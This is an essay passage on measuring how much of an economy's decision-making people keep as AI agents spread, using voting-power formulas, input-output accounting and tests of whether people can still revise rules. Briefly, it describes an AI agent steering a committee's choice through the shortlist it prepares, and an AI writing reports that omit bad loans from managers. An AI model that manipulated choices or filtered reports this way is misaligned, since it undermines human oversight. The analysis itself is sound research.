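An AI agent prepares a shortlist of two suppliers. If it puts forward the local and national dairies, the local dairy wins by two votes to one. If it puts forward the national dairy and the co-operative, the national dairy wins. If it puts forward the co-operative and the local dairy, the co-operative wins. The agent can therefore get any of the three suppliers chosen without casting a vote, even if the managers always vote honestly.

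The coalition measures stay the same, since any two managers are still decisive. Douer and Meyer's formula can detect the agent's influence only if Y includes the shortlist. If the managers' rankings don't change, anyone who sees the shortlist can predict the winner, so the human score is 0. If the statistician starts the calculation at the vote, the managers score 1, because the agent made no recommendation between the two finalists.

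Preferences often don't form a circle like this, but a shortlist can still reduce the managers' share of the decision. Suppose 20 dairies bid for the contract, each equally likely to win, and the agent cuts the list to two, which the managers are equally likely to choose. Choosing among all 20 involves log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of uncertainty, and the managers resolve only one bit. Their score is 1/4.3, or about 0.23, no matter how long they debate the final two.

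The supermarket could test the agent's filtering by putting a discarded dairy back on a random sample of shortlists. If the managers hardly ever choose the restored dairy, the agent is mostly saving them reading time. If they often choose it, the agent has been removing dairies they would have chosen.

A committee with AI members also needs a way to divide the credit for a particular vote. Douer and Meyer describe an older formula that gives each member on the winning side a responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other members' votes, that would make that member's vote decisive. In a 3–2 vote each winner scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. In a 5–0 vote each scores one-third, because two other votes would have to change first. The human score could then be the people's total divided by the total for all members, which would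 be two-thirds if two managers and an AI agent win 3–2. Douer and Meyer reject the formula for designing systems because it evaluates a known set of past actions. That is less of a drawback for an annual account, which also covers past actions, but the formula still doesn't account for who wrote the shortlist.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A chief executive who decided everything personally would also fit that description, so whether it indicates a loss of human agency depends on who is in the coalition. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says people might not recover from such a state if AI systems held the power, because the systems would have to hand control back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

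### When people agree because the AI is right

A supermarket buyer might object to all these measures, saying she rarely overrules her agent because its choices match what she wants. A good human assistant would also get most things right, and nobody would say that the assistant had taken over. *Who's in Charge?* partly supports her. It treats deference as disempowering only when people end up with distorted beliefs or acting against their own values.

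In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots daily. The experience participants reported most often was feeling more able to shape their lives. Some linked this to concrete results, such as higher pay or getting help for an autistic child.

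But satisfaction is weak evidence that the AI is serving someone well. One business owner in the study learned ten hours before a meeting with investors that her chatbot had not produced a promised presentation, yet she had no intention of giving up the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains or lasting ability. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

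A more direct test is whether the agent's orders change when the buyer changes her mind. If she tells it to favour local dairies and its orders shift accordingly, she influences them. As with the bank manager's lending rule, the credit belongs to her instruction, not to each later approval. If the agent ignores the instruction and she keeps approving its orders, her approval shows only that she isn't checking them.

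Her instructions will also leave some choices open that the agent settles just as she would have wished. The agent still made those decisions, so a low human score is correct. How worrying that score is depends partly on whether she could take the work back. A buyer who accepts 99% of the agent's orders probably could if she catches most planted errors, but if she misses them, she may no longer know enough about milk to do the buying herself.

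## Calculating the human share across a supply chain

Suppose a statistician has collected decision weights and human scores for every industry. She then knows each industry's direct human share, which is the human part of the weighted decisions made inside it. A product's embodied human share also includes its suppliers' decisions, so to find it she needs to know how much of each industry's output went into the product. She can work this out with the calculation that found 17 cents of software behind a dollar of bread. This section applies that calculation to decisions only as an illustration, and the industries and figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

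### From final demand to total output

Everything an industry produces goes either to other industries or to final demand. *The Input-Output Analysis Computational Workbook* (2021), a set of exercises that accompanies a textbook on the subject, writes this as

x = Ax + f

where x lists the output of each industry and f lists the final demand for each industry's product. The matrix A contains the recipes. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i that industry j buys for each dollar of its own output, so Ax is everything that industries buy from one another. Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Solving for x gives

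x = (I − A)⁻¹f

The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. Each column corresponds to one product and lists how much each industry must produce, directly or indirectly, to deliver a dollar's worth of that product to a final buyer.

The inverse is also the sum of an endless series:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The first term, I, is the product itself. A is what its maker buys, A² is what the maker's suppliers buy to fill those orders, and so on back through the chain. The series has a finite sum only if the rounds eventually shrink. According to *Sandpile Economics* (2026), the sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of A (roughly, the long-run factor by which purchases grow from one round to the next) is below 1. An economy meets this condition if every industry spends less than a dollar on inputs for each dollar of output.

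The more slowly the rounds shrink, the further up the chain a researcher has to look. In one of the workbook's exercises, agriculture spends 82 cents of each dollar on inputs and manufacturing spends almost 89. The first five terms of the series account for little more than half of the output that final buyers' purchases require, and it takes 57 rounds to get within 10 cents of the exact answer. In an economy like that, a firm that asked only its direct suppliers about who makes their decisions would miss most of the chain.

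To get from output to decisions, the statistician needs two more lists. The first, d, gives each industry's decision intensity, the total decision weight per dollar of its output. The second, h, gives the human part of that intensity, which is d multiplied by the industry's direct human share. Timmer and de Vries, in *Revealed Comparative Advantage at the Task Level*, do the same with labour, using figures such as the hours that technical professionals in Hungarian electronics work per euro of output. For decisions, the calculation is

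embodied decisions = d(I − A)⁻¹

embodied human decisions = h(I − A)⁻¹

Each line gives one number per product. A product's embodied human share is its number in the second line divided by its number in the first.

Each decision has to be assigned to exactly one industry so that the calculation doesn't count it twice. The simplest rule is to assign it to the industry of the firm that makes it. Prices set by a retailer's own pricing agent are then retail decisions, while routes that a delivery company plans for the retailer are logistics decisions.

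### A worked example

An example economy has three industries. For each dollar of output, retail buys 30 cents of logistics and 20 cents of software, logistics buys 20 cents of software, and software buys 10 cents of logistics. Each decision counts in proportion to the money at stake in it. Retail and logistics each have 10 cents at stake per dollar of output, and software has 20 cents. The direct human share is 80% in retail, 50% in logistics and 10% in software.

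When a household spends a dollar in a shop, retail has to produce a dollar of output. Call the logistics output this requires L and the software output S. Retail needs 0.3 of logistics, and the software firms need another 0.1 for each dollar they produce. Retail also needs 0.2 of software, and the logistics firms need 0.2 for each dollar they produce. So

L = 0.3 + 0.1S

S = 0.2 + 0.2L

Substituting the second equation into the first gives L = 0.32 + 0.02L, so L = 0.32/0.98, or about 0.327. S is then about 0.265. Multiplying these outputs by the decision intensities gives the decisions behind the household's dollar. (The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

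| Industry | Output needed (dollars) | Decision weight (cents) | Direct human share | Human part (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1.000 | 10.00 | 80% | 8.00 |
| Logistics | 0.327 | 3.27 | 50% | 1.63 |
| Software | 0.265 | 5.31 | 10% | 0.53 |
| All three | | 18.57 | | 10.16 |

The embodied human share of retail is 10.16/18.57, or 54.7%. Anyone who looked only inside the shops would have said 80%.

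The same steps give an embodied share of 38.6% for a dollar of logistics sold to a final buyer, compared with a direct share of 50%. For software, the embodied share is 11.9%, slightly above the direct share of 10%, because software firms buy from an industry where people make more of the decisions than in software.

Working through the rounds one at a time shows where the gap between 80% and 54.7% comes from.

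| Round | Decision weight added (cents) | Human part (cents) | Human share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail itself | 10.00 | 8.00 | 80.0% |
| Retail's suppliers | 7.00 | 1.90 | 58.2% |
| Their suppliers | 1.40 | 0.22 | 55.0% |
| One step further back | 0.14 | 0.04 | 54.8% |
| All rounds | 18.57 | 10.16 | 54.7% |

Direct suppliers account for most of the fall, and after three rounds of suppliers the answer is almost exact. It converges much faster than in the workbook's exercise because these industries spend only 10 to 50 cents of each dollar on inputs.

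*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the supply chains that AI depends on, cites evidence of a similar problem in trade, where measures of countries' exposure to foreign shocks are too low because links further up the chain are hidden.

The calculation also accounts for outsourcing, as when the supermarket raised its human share from 60% to 100% by handing its van routes to a delivery company. In an embodied account, the 40 automated route decisions move from the supermarket to its supplier but still count toward the same groceries, so the share remains 60%. Timmer and de Vries describe the equivalent change for value added, in which a firm's own intensity falls and its purchases rise when it outsources an activity. The recipes and intensities therefore have to come from the same year, since combining new recipes with old intensities would count the outsourced decisions twice.

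### Why the total doesn't change

Suppose final buyers in this economy spend $100 million on retail, $20 million on logistics and $10 million on software. The industries must then produce $100 million, $54.1 million and $40.8 million respectively. The decisions made inside the three industries have a total weight of $23.57 million, of which people account for $11.52 million, or 48.9%.

Adding up the decisions embodied in what final buyers purchased gives the following.

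| Product | Final demand ($ million) | Embodied decisions ($ million) | Human part ($ million) | Embodied human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 100 | 18.57 | 10.16 | 54.7% |
| Logistics | 20 | 2.86 | 1.10 | 38.6% |
| Software | 10 | 2.14 | 0.26 | 11.9% |
| Total | 130 | 23.57 | 11.52 | 48.9% |

The two totals are equal for any figures. The decisions embodied in all final purchases are d(I − A)⁻¹f. Since (I − A)⁻¹f is x, the output of every industry, this total equals dx, the sum of the decisions taken inside the industries. The same holds for h, and therefore for the human share.

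Researchers use the same identity for labour. Los, de Vries and Ye (2023), in *Labour Market Inequalities*, note that if they estimate the employment behind every final product in every country, the results sum to the labour that each industry actually used. The sum is complete only if it covers the supply chain of every final product, including services and farm products as well as manufactured goods.

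So for the world as a whole, the method adds nothing to a survey of industries. The survey would show whether people make a smaller share of the world's decisions than they did ten years ago, without the need to calculate a Leontief inverse.

The method does show whose purchases depend on which decisions. Suppose all the retail firms are in one country, Shopland, and all the logistics and software firms are in another, Codeland. Shopland's residents buy the $100 million of retail, and Codeland's residents buy the rest.

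| | Decisions taken in the country ($ million) | Human share | Decisions behind residents' purchases ($ million) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopland | 10.00 | 80.0% | 18.57 | 54.7% |
| Codeland | 13.57 | 25.9% | 5.00 | 27.1% |
| World | 23.57 | 48.9% | 23.57 | 48.9% |

Shopland's government could require shops to keep people in charge and report a high human share of 80%, even though its residents relied on foreign firms for almost half of the decisions behind their purchases. If Shopland's own firms replaced their remaining buyers with AI agents, both of its figures would fall. If Codeland's firms automated further, only the second would fall. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment because Shopland's voters can change the law for their own shops but have no vote in Codeland.

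### Fixed recipes

The model assumes that industries use all their inputs in fixed proportion to output, so they can't substitute one input for another, even when prices change (United Nations, "Modelling Applications of Input-Output Tables," in *Handbook on Supply and Use Tables and Input-Output Tables*, 2018).

This assumption is acceptable in an account of a past year, because the account uses the recipes that firms followed in that year. It is more of a problem when someone uses the account to estimate what would happen if buyers behaved differently. In an account that counts decisions, for instance, households that bought 10% more groceries would often not cause 10% more decisions, since a supermarket sets one price for milk however many cartons it sells. Weighting decisions by the money at stake makes proportionality more plausible, because the same price decision would affect 10% more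 sales.

The assumption that firms don't substitute one input for another is harder to defend in a forecast. If AI route planning became much cheaper, logistics firms would probably buy more of it and employ fewer planners, which would change both their mix of inputs and their direct human share. A forecast based on last year's figures would miss both changes.

### One average product per industry

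The calculation also treats every dollar of logistics as the same, whoever buys it. More precisely, as Majeau-Bettez, Pauliuk and colleagues (2016) state in *Balance issues in input–output analysis*, an industry may sell a mixture of products as long as every buyer gets the same mixture. For example, treating all batteries as one product would give wrong results for lead if carmakers bought mostly lead-acid batteries and laptop makers mostly lithium-ion ones.

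The same could happen with decisions. Suppose retailers hire only carriers that leave most routing to AI and have a direct human share of 20%. If the logistics industry averages 50%, the share at the remaining carriers must be about 87%. If the carriers are otherwise alike, the true embodied human share of retail is 50.4%, a little below the 54.7% calculated from the industry average. The error is much larger for people who buy logistics directly, such as a household that hires a removal firm. Their true figure is 65.3%, but the figure in the account is 38.6%.

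The total for the economy is still 48.9%, because the mistake only moves human decisions from one product to another. Majeau-Bettez and colleagues point out more generally that an account of an observed year's final demand always balances, even when its product groups are badly mixed. Matching totals are therefore not evidence that the figures for individual products are right.

Firms in the same industry differ a great deal in what they buy. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, studied almost every supplier link in Hungary in 2019, covering 243,399 firms. For pairs of firms in the same industry, they measured how much of their spending went to the same supplying industries. Among makers of computers and electronics with more than 35 suppliers, the average overlap was only about a third. Among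 those with five or fewer suppliers, at least half of the pairs had practically no overlap.

Diem and colleagues simulated how disruptions spread from firm to firm, then repeated the simulation using only the industry table. The second simulation's estimates of economic losses were off by up to 37%. The error in an account of decisions may be different, because a disruption can stop a customer's production altogether. But an account based on an industry table also assumes that each firm buys what its industry buys on average, which was clearly false for most of these firms.

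Wood and Lenzen (2009) give a similar warning about their Australian results in *Structural path decomposition*. Their table combined sheep and cattle, so both had the same greenhouse gas emissions per dollar, although their actual emissions differ considerably. They recommend using a more detailed table before basing policy on the results. For decisions based on the human share, the most useful detail would be to separate highly automated firms from the rest of their industry.

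### When decisions are cheap

An input-output table divides a supplier's decisions among its customers by how much each pays. This works for flour if every baker pays about the same price. *Physical and Monetary Input-Output Analysis* attributes differences between the results of dollar and tonne tables to what each assumes about prices. Jakobs, Schulte and Pauliuk (2021), in *Price Variance in Hybrid-LCA Leads to Significant Uncertainty in Carbon Footprints*, used trade records to estimate how much the price of a commodity varies, then recalculated the carbon footprint of Swiss households. For the part of the footprint that depended on an input-output table, they found a 95% range from 28% below the median to 90% above it.

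Prices for AI vary far more than commodity prices. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected prices for 318 models in March 2026 and found that a million tokens of input cost from one cent to $150, a 15,000-fold range. These prices don't convert directly into numbers of decisions, because more expensive models may make better decisions and a decision can take ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Still, two firms that each spend $1,000 on AI could be buying very different amounts of decision-making, and the table would show the same amount for both.

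Falling prices cause a separate error, which always makes AI look less important. Du found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. Suppose the price of software halves in the three-industry economy. Every firm uses as much software as before, makes the same decisions and keeps the savings as profit. Retail now spends 10 cents on software per dollar of output, down from 20. If the statistician still assumes that a dollar of software carries 20 cents of decisions, the account omits half of the software industry's decisions, and the embodied human share of retail rises from 54.7% to 62.2%, even though people make no more of the decisions than before.

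She can correct this by remeasuring the software industry's decision intensity. The stakes haven't changed but the industry's revenue has halved, so a dollar of software now carries 40 cents of decisions, and the share returns to 54.7%. With prices falling this fast, intensities even a year or two old could seriously overstate the human share.

New intensities don't account for customers who buy different things from the same industry. The calculation assigns the industry's average both to a shop that spends 20 cents of each dollar on till software and to one that spends it on an AI service that chooses its suppliers. Measuring purchases in decisions instead of dollars doesn't necessarily help, because Majeau-Bettez and colleagues show that tables in physical units fail in the same way if their product groups are too mixed. In their example, which measures farm products in kilograms, each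 kilogram sold to the energy industry contains more than twice as much carbon as one sold to final buyers. Splitting the product group works better. For software, that means separating AI services from the rest, which the official American tables don't do.

Some purchases also matter much more than their cost suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* describes how a single decision by the only supplier of a specialised input can affect everything further down the chain, because customers can't easily switch. Suppose a firm sells a scheduling system to nearly every carrier for a small fee. The carriers' payments are a poor measure of how much depends on an AI agent's choice to change the system's rules. Decision weights can capture this if the statistician bases them on the stakes for the carriers and their customers rather than on the firm's revenue. She must then avoid counting the same stakes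 again when the carriers use the schedules.

Software is also hard to trace because firms often buy it as an investment, which input-output tables normally put under final demand. A planning system that a carrier buys once and uses for years therefore doesn't appear among the carrier's inputs. Researchers can add the use of such equipment and software back in. Hertwich, Jiang and Liu, in *The Path Extraction Method and its Application to Machinery and Equipment*, use an American table with capital accounts, which link industries to the capital goods they use. Doing the same for decisions would require a rule for counting stored judgment, since people may have made the choices built into the system years earlier.

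### Tracing single supply paths

A retailer can't tell from a figure of 54.7% which suppliers account for the automated part. Structural path analysis can identify them because it keeps the terms of the series separate instead of adding them up. Wood and Lenzen describe the method as "unravelling" the Leontief inverse. The weight of one path is the product of the recipe amounts along it and the decision intensity of the industry at its far end. For example, suppose retail buys 0.3 of logistics per dollar, logistics buys 0.2 of software per dollar, and software has a decision intensity of 20 cents per dollar. The decisions that software firms take for retail's carriers then weigh 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 cents.

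| Path to the household's dollar | Decision weight (cents) | By people (cents) | By AI (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail itself | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| Software → retail | 4.00 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Logistics → retail | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Software → logistics → retail | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Logistics → software → retail | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All longer paths | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The largest source of AI decisions is the software that retail buys directly, which contributes almost twice as much as the AI inside the shops. A retailer that wanted a higher embodied human share might therefore start with its software supplier. If it switched to a software firm with a direct human share of 30%, its own embodied human share would rise from 54.7% to 59.0%. Integrated Sustainability Analysis' *Structural Path Analysis a tool for informed decision-making towards TBL sustainability*, a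 University of Sydney web page, recommends using structural path analysis in the same way for environmental and social impacts, since a company controls its own purchasing and can replace suppliers that do badly.

Paths can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. Wood and Lenzen ranked the supply paths that did most to change Australia's greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2005. Households spent relatively less on meat to eat at home, which lowered emissions, but restaurants and other businesses in the trade sector used more meat, which raised them. Similarly, supermarkets could give more decisions back to their staff while their carriers gave more to AI, and the embodied share of groceries would hardly change.

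A real table has too many paths to list. With 402 industries, a product has 402 possible paths with one supplier, 161,604 with two and almost 65 million with three. Analysts therefore ignore any path that contributes less than a chosen fraction of the total. In a study of American construction machinery, Hertwich and colleagues had to set this cut-off below 0.5% to see anything beyond the first tier of suppliers. A cut-off could hide a lot of automation spread over thousands of small paths, so analysts should also report how much of the total the listed paths leave out.

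Each path in the table covers only the decisions made in the industry at its far end. To find a whole chain that runs with almost no human decisions, the analyst has to add up the decisions at every stop. At the industry averages, the three stops in the chain from software through logistics to retail have 14.2 cents of decisions per dollar of retail sales, and people account for 9.62 cents, or 68%. An online shop in this chain might use AI agents to choose its stock and set its prices, so that its direct human share is 3%. If it hires a carrier with a share of 5%, which uses a typical software firm with a share of 10%, and the amounts at stake stay the same, people account for only 0.57 cents of the 14.2, or 4%.

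An industry table can't show this chain, because it averages the online shop with thousands of shops where people still choose the stock. To find it, researchers need records of which firms buy from which. Diem and colleagues list Japan, Belgium and Hungary among the countries with nearly complete records of such purchases.

Such records could also improve the main calculation. *Extracting Embodied Energy Paths from Input-Output Tables* compares two ways of measuring the energy behind a product. The Leontief inverse covers practically the whole chain, but its assumptions make it unreliable. A study of the actual production processes is accurate for the steps it includes but leaves others out. A retailer could combine the two by asking its main software supplier and its largest carriers how they make decisions, and using industry averages for everyone else. In the three-industry example, answers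 from the retailer's direct suppliers would cover 7 of the 8.57 cents of decisions made outside the shops.

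## Crediting earlier decisions, and those of buyers, suppliers and owners

The calculation so far covers decisions that people and AI systems make in a single year. But people settled much of what happens in a supply chain before the year began, for example through the bank's lending rule and the carriers' planning systems. Stored judgment means past human decisions that still affect outcomes through software, rules, equipment or trained models. If AI systems make 90% of the software industry's decisions but rely on stored judgment, a statistician has to choose how much credit to give the people who made those earlier decisions.

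### Labour with a date attached

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to count the labour in a machine. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist, proposed a solution in 1960, which a blogger summarises in *Notes on Sraffa's Production, Chapter 6* (2013). He started with the labour that makes a product directly. Then he replaced the product's materials with the labour and materials that had made them a year earlier, replaced those materials in the same way, and so on. This turns the price of the product into a series of dated quantities of labour:

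price = wL₀ + wL₁(1 + r) + wL₂(1 + r)² + …

Here w is the wage, r is the yearly rate of profit, and Lₙ is the labour done n years before the last stage of production. Some materials always remain that haven't been traced back to labour, but after enough steps this remainder is too small to matter, as long as r is below its maximum.

Without the wages and profits, this is the series behind the Leontief inverse, with a date on each round. L₁ is the labour of the direct suppliers, and L₂ is the labour of their suppliers. Sraffa got the dates by counting steps rather than finding out when anyone did the work, and he assumed today's production methods at every step. The *Notes* object that people began with labour alone, then made simple tools and later complicated ones, so it is a mistake to suppose that production was always as it is now.

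The objection matters a great deal for decisions. Suppose AI agents now write all new software, using only software that other agents wrote. With today's methods, a statistician would find no human decisions behind a program, however many steps back she traced. If she followed the program's actual history, she would always reach people, because people wrote the first programs and the text that the first language models learned from.

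Luigi Pasinetti, another Italian economist, regrouped the economy by final product in *The Notion of Vertical Integration in Economic Analysis* (1973). Each of his vertically integrated sectors contains all the labour and productive capacity behind one final good. The bread sector, for example, includes the bakeries and the parts of the farms, mills and software firms that work for them. He later added the investment needed for growth to each sector. In *The Solow–Pasinetti debate on productivity measurement* (2023), Garbellini and Wirkierman recast his approach in input-output terms and point out that it values existing equipment by the labour needed to reproduce it with current techniques, without reference to dated labour.

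Under Pasinetti's approach, a planning system that forty programmers designed in 2021 would count as mostly AI work if agents would write its replacement today. The figure is useful for judging how a carrier would cope if it had to rebuild the system, but it is little help in identifying who chose the priorities the system follows now.

In the same tradition, *Weak sectors and weak ties?* (Cresti and Virgillito, 2025) uses the labour embodied in international supply chains as a proxy for knowledge, and argues that industries lose capabilities when they send work abroad. Its results for 38 countries from 2000 to 2019 suggest that this can harm an industry's productivity. But hours of work are better evidence that people once knew how to do something than that their choices still determine what happens.

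### How carbon accountants handle equipment

Equipment causes the same problem in carbon accounting as software bought as an investment, because input-output tables count both as final demand. *Endogenising capital in multi-regional input-output models* (Södersten, 2019) found that investment goods made up 24% of the world's final demand in 2007 but accounted for 30% of greenhouse gas emissions. Counting these goods as inputs to the industries that used them substantially raised the carbon footprints of consumer purchases, with larger increases for services than for goods. *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment* puts the increase in consumption-based carbon footprints at 7% to 48%.

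*Consumption-based greenhouse gas emissions accounting with capital stock change* compares two standard ways to make the move. The flow matrix method records which industries use which kinds of equipment. The augmentation method adds capital to the table as one extra industry, so every buyer gets the same mixture of capital. The flow matrix method is more accurate in theory, but most researchers have used augmentation because it needs much less data. The mixture matters for stored judgment because a shop's tills and a bank's lending model hold very different kinds of past decisions.

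Neither method deals with age by itself. Ye, Hertwich and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the Environmental Pressures of China's Capital Development to Global Final Consumption*, sorted equipment by the year in which each industry bought it, and calculated the emissions from making it with that year's recipes and emission rates. They then assumed that equipment loses a constant percentage δ of its remaining value each year. The part of an asset bought in year t that production uses up in year n is therefore

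δ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ

If δ is 20%, the asset loses 20% of its original value in the first year, 16% in the second and 12.8% in the third. Ye and colleagues found that only 35% of the capital that China acquired from 1995 to 2015 had been used up by the end of the period. Ignoring this delay would cause errors of −61% to +114% in estimates of China's environmental footprints.

A later paper, *Allocating capital-associated CO2 emissions along the full lifespan of capital investments* (Ye, Krol and colleagues, 2023), uses the term "historically committed" for past emissions assigned to later production. It estimates that investments made between 1995 and 2017 will account for about 10% of the responsibility for China's emissions in 2030.

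A statistician could date stored judgment in the same way, by looking up how much of the software was people's work in the year it was written. The depreciation formula needs a change, however. The emissions from building a steelworks occur once, so the yearly charges have to add up to that amount. A lending rule settles a new set of loans every year, and each set brings new decision weight. The rule-writer's share of the credit should therefore fade in line with the part of the asset that remains, (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ. At a depreciation rate of 20% a year, that leaves 0.8⁵, or about 33%, after five years.

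### Three ways to give credit

Nobody appears to have published a rule for crediting past human decisions in an account like this, so the three rules compared here are illustrations. They use the example economy of retail, logistics and software, in which people make 10% of the software industry's decisions. Suppose the other 90% all rest on human judgment stored in rules, code and training data five years ago, and the figures for retail and logistics stay the same.

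| Rule | Human share in software | Embodied human share of retail | Retail's share if software firms automate their last human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count live decisions only | 10% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| Let stored judgment fade by 20% a year | 39.5% | 63.2% | 61.2% |
| Credit stored judgment in full | 100% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

With fading, the human share in software is the 10% that people decide now plus 33% of the remaining 90%. Retail's share changes by almost 26 percentage points depending on the rule, although nobody in the economy behaves differently.

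Full credit fails in the last column, where software firms hand over every remaining decision and the score doesn't change. If the statistician also gave full credit to shops and carriers, every product would score 100%, even after the last person had left. Every AI system comes directly or indirectly from human work, so a measure that credits every human source can't show a loss of control.

Even if AI still depends on people's work, that doesn't justify giving those people full credit for its decisions. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI models must be trained on data generated by workers, and models a labour market in which that data becomes obsolete. Even with a 90% lower rate of obsolescence, people in the model retrain and remain useful, and long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%. If the hypothesis holds, this is a reason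 to expect jobs to survive. But a loan officer whose old files trained the bank's lending model has no say in how it treats next year's applicants.

Counting only live decisions fails in the opposite way. In the year the bank manager set her cut-off of 620, she settled 970,000 of the bank's million loans. Suppose she reads the results every month of the following year and sees no reason to change the cut-off. Her measured contribution would fall from 97% to nothing unless she entered the same number again each January.

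Fading seems a reasonable compromise, but the 20% rate is arbitrary, and the choice of rate can change which of two firms looks more human. Sraffa found a similar effect with two products that differ only in when some of their labour was done. One, an old wine, has 20 extra units of labour from eight years earlier. The other, a chest made of old oak, has 19 extra units from the current year and one from 25 years earlier. As the rate of profit rises from zero to 25%, the wine's price relative to the chest's rises, falls and rises again.

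The same thing can happen to a human share. Suppose the decisions at each of two supermarkets have a total weight of 100. At Northmart, rules that people wrote two years ago settle decisions with a weight of 60, and AI agents decide the rest. At Southmart, people decide 30 on the day, rules written ten years ago settle another 40, and agents decide the rest.

| Fading per year | Northmart's human share | Southmart's human share |
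|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 10% | 49% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% | 34% |
| 30% | 29% | 31% |

Anyone who wanted Southmart to come out ahead could argue for either very slow or very fast fading.

### Whether anyone could still change the rule

The manager who reads the monthly results and leaves her cut-off at 620 has arguably made a decision, because she could have changed it. If she has retired and nobody remembers why the bank chose 620, keeping it is not a decision. This suggests giving credit for stored judgment only if a living person could revise the instruction and would notice if it needed revising.

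The bank could test both conditions on a copy of its lending system. It would simulate a change that makes the cut-off unsuitable, such as a sharp rise in unemployment among borrowers, and send the manager the reports she normally gets. If she reported the problem, the bank would ask her to correct the rule in the copy, to see whether she had the authority and knowledge to do so. The credit could then equal the fraction of these tests she passed. The next table assumes that a manager who still reviews the rule passes 90% of them.

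| State of the lending rule | Live decisions only | Fading by 20% a year | Full credit | Revision test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year old, and the manager reviews it monthly | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Five years old, and the manager reviews it monthly | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One year old, but the manager has left and nobody reviews it | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

Fading reduces a rule's credit as the rule ages, so it gives the abandoned rule more credit than the older one that someone still watches. The revision test correctly gives the older rule more credit.

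It also gives a sensible answer for trained models. The millions of people whose writing a language model learned from can't revise what it does, so they get no credit. The developer's staff can retrain the model, but they would be unlikely to notice that one supermarket's agent had begun to favour the wrong dairy. The supermarket's buyer might notice, and if she can correct the agent's instructions, she gets credit for the choices they determine.

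If people can revise the instructions behind 40% of the AI decisions in the software industry and notice half of the planted problems, a fifth of the industry's 90% AI share counts as human. This raises software's human share to 28% and retail's embodied share to 59.9%. If all the staff who understood those instructions resigned, retail's figure would drop to 54.7% in the same year. With fading, it would still be 57.5% after five more years without review.

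The test would be expensive, so firms would have to run it on a random sample of instructions, including the obscure ones. It would also have to use the reports managers ordinarily see. If an AI system writes those reports and leaves out the bad loans, a manager can't notice them, and a test that showed her the raw figures would overstate what she would notice in practice. A harder problem is that a manager under heavy pressure from competitors might pass the test on a copy but leave the real rule alone because changing it would put her firm at too great a disadvantage. Records of what managers did after real problems would be a useful check.

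### From buyer to supplier and back

An embodied account assigns each decision to the final buyer whose spending paid for it, even if that buyer had no influence on the decision. A household that buys milk gives the supermarket a reason to order transport, but it doesn't choose the route. The supermarket's software supplier buys nothing from either of them, but it can change what the household gets when the milk runs out.

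In 1958 the economist Ambica Ghosh published a model that reverses the direction of the Leontief model, which runs from buyer to supplier. Ghosh's model holds fixed the share of an industry's output that goes to each customer, and follows the output forward. In the three-industry economy, with the same final demand as before, software firms sell 49% of their output to retail, 26.5% to logistics and 24.5% to final buyers.

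For a past year, statisticians get the same result whether they trace decisions forward or back. Of all the decisions inside the software industry, 65% end up in retail products, 10% in logistics sold to final buyers and 25% in software sold to final buyers. Altimiras-Martin (2016) calls the models "algebraically equivalent" in *The analytical complementarity of input-driven and output-driven models*.

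They give very different forecasts. In Ghosh's model, if software firms produce more, carriers and shops also produce more because they receive more software, even if they have no extra drivers or stock. For this reason, economists have largely stopped using the model to predict quantities. The economist Erik Dietzenbacher proposed reading it as a model of prices instead, in which suppliers pass higher costs on to their customers. *About the reinterpretation of the Ghosh model as a price model* rejects this reading, arguing that the model doesn't determine prices, and Altimiras-Martin also calls the reading misleading.

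In an account of decisions, Ghosh's calculation is a reasonable way to list the customers exposed to an industry's choices, but it measures influence poorly because, like Leontief's, it divides everything according to payments.

### Dividing the credit

If both the supermarket and the household report all the decisions behind the groceries, they report the same decisions twice. The same problem arose with environmental footprints when companies began to calculate their own. *Shared Producer and Consumer Responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) explains that adding companies' footprints to consumers' footprints gives more than the national total. Gallego and Lenzen had earlier set out a method, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, for dividing an impact among consumers, producers, workers and investors so that their shares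 add up to the total.

Each producer in such a scheme keeps a fraction of the responsibility and passes the rest to its customer, so the result depends on the fraction. Temurshoev and Miller say in *Distance-based shared responsibility* that Lenzen and colleagues tied this fraction to value added, as an approximation of a producer's control over its production recipe.

For each dollar of sales, retail buys software that contains 4 cents of decisions. Value added is 90% of a software firm's revenue, so the software firms keep 3.6 cents and pass 0.4 cents to the shops. Value added is 50% of a shop's revenue, so the shops keep 0.2 cents and pass 0.2 cents to the household. The household's part falls from 4 cents to 0.2 cents, and the total is still 4 cents.

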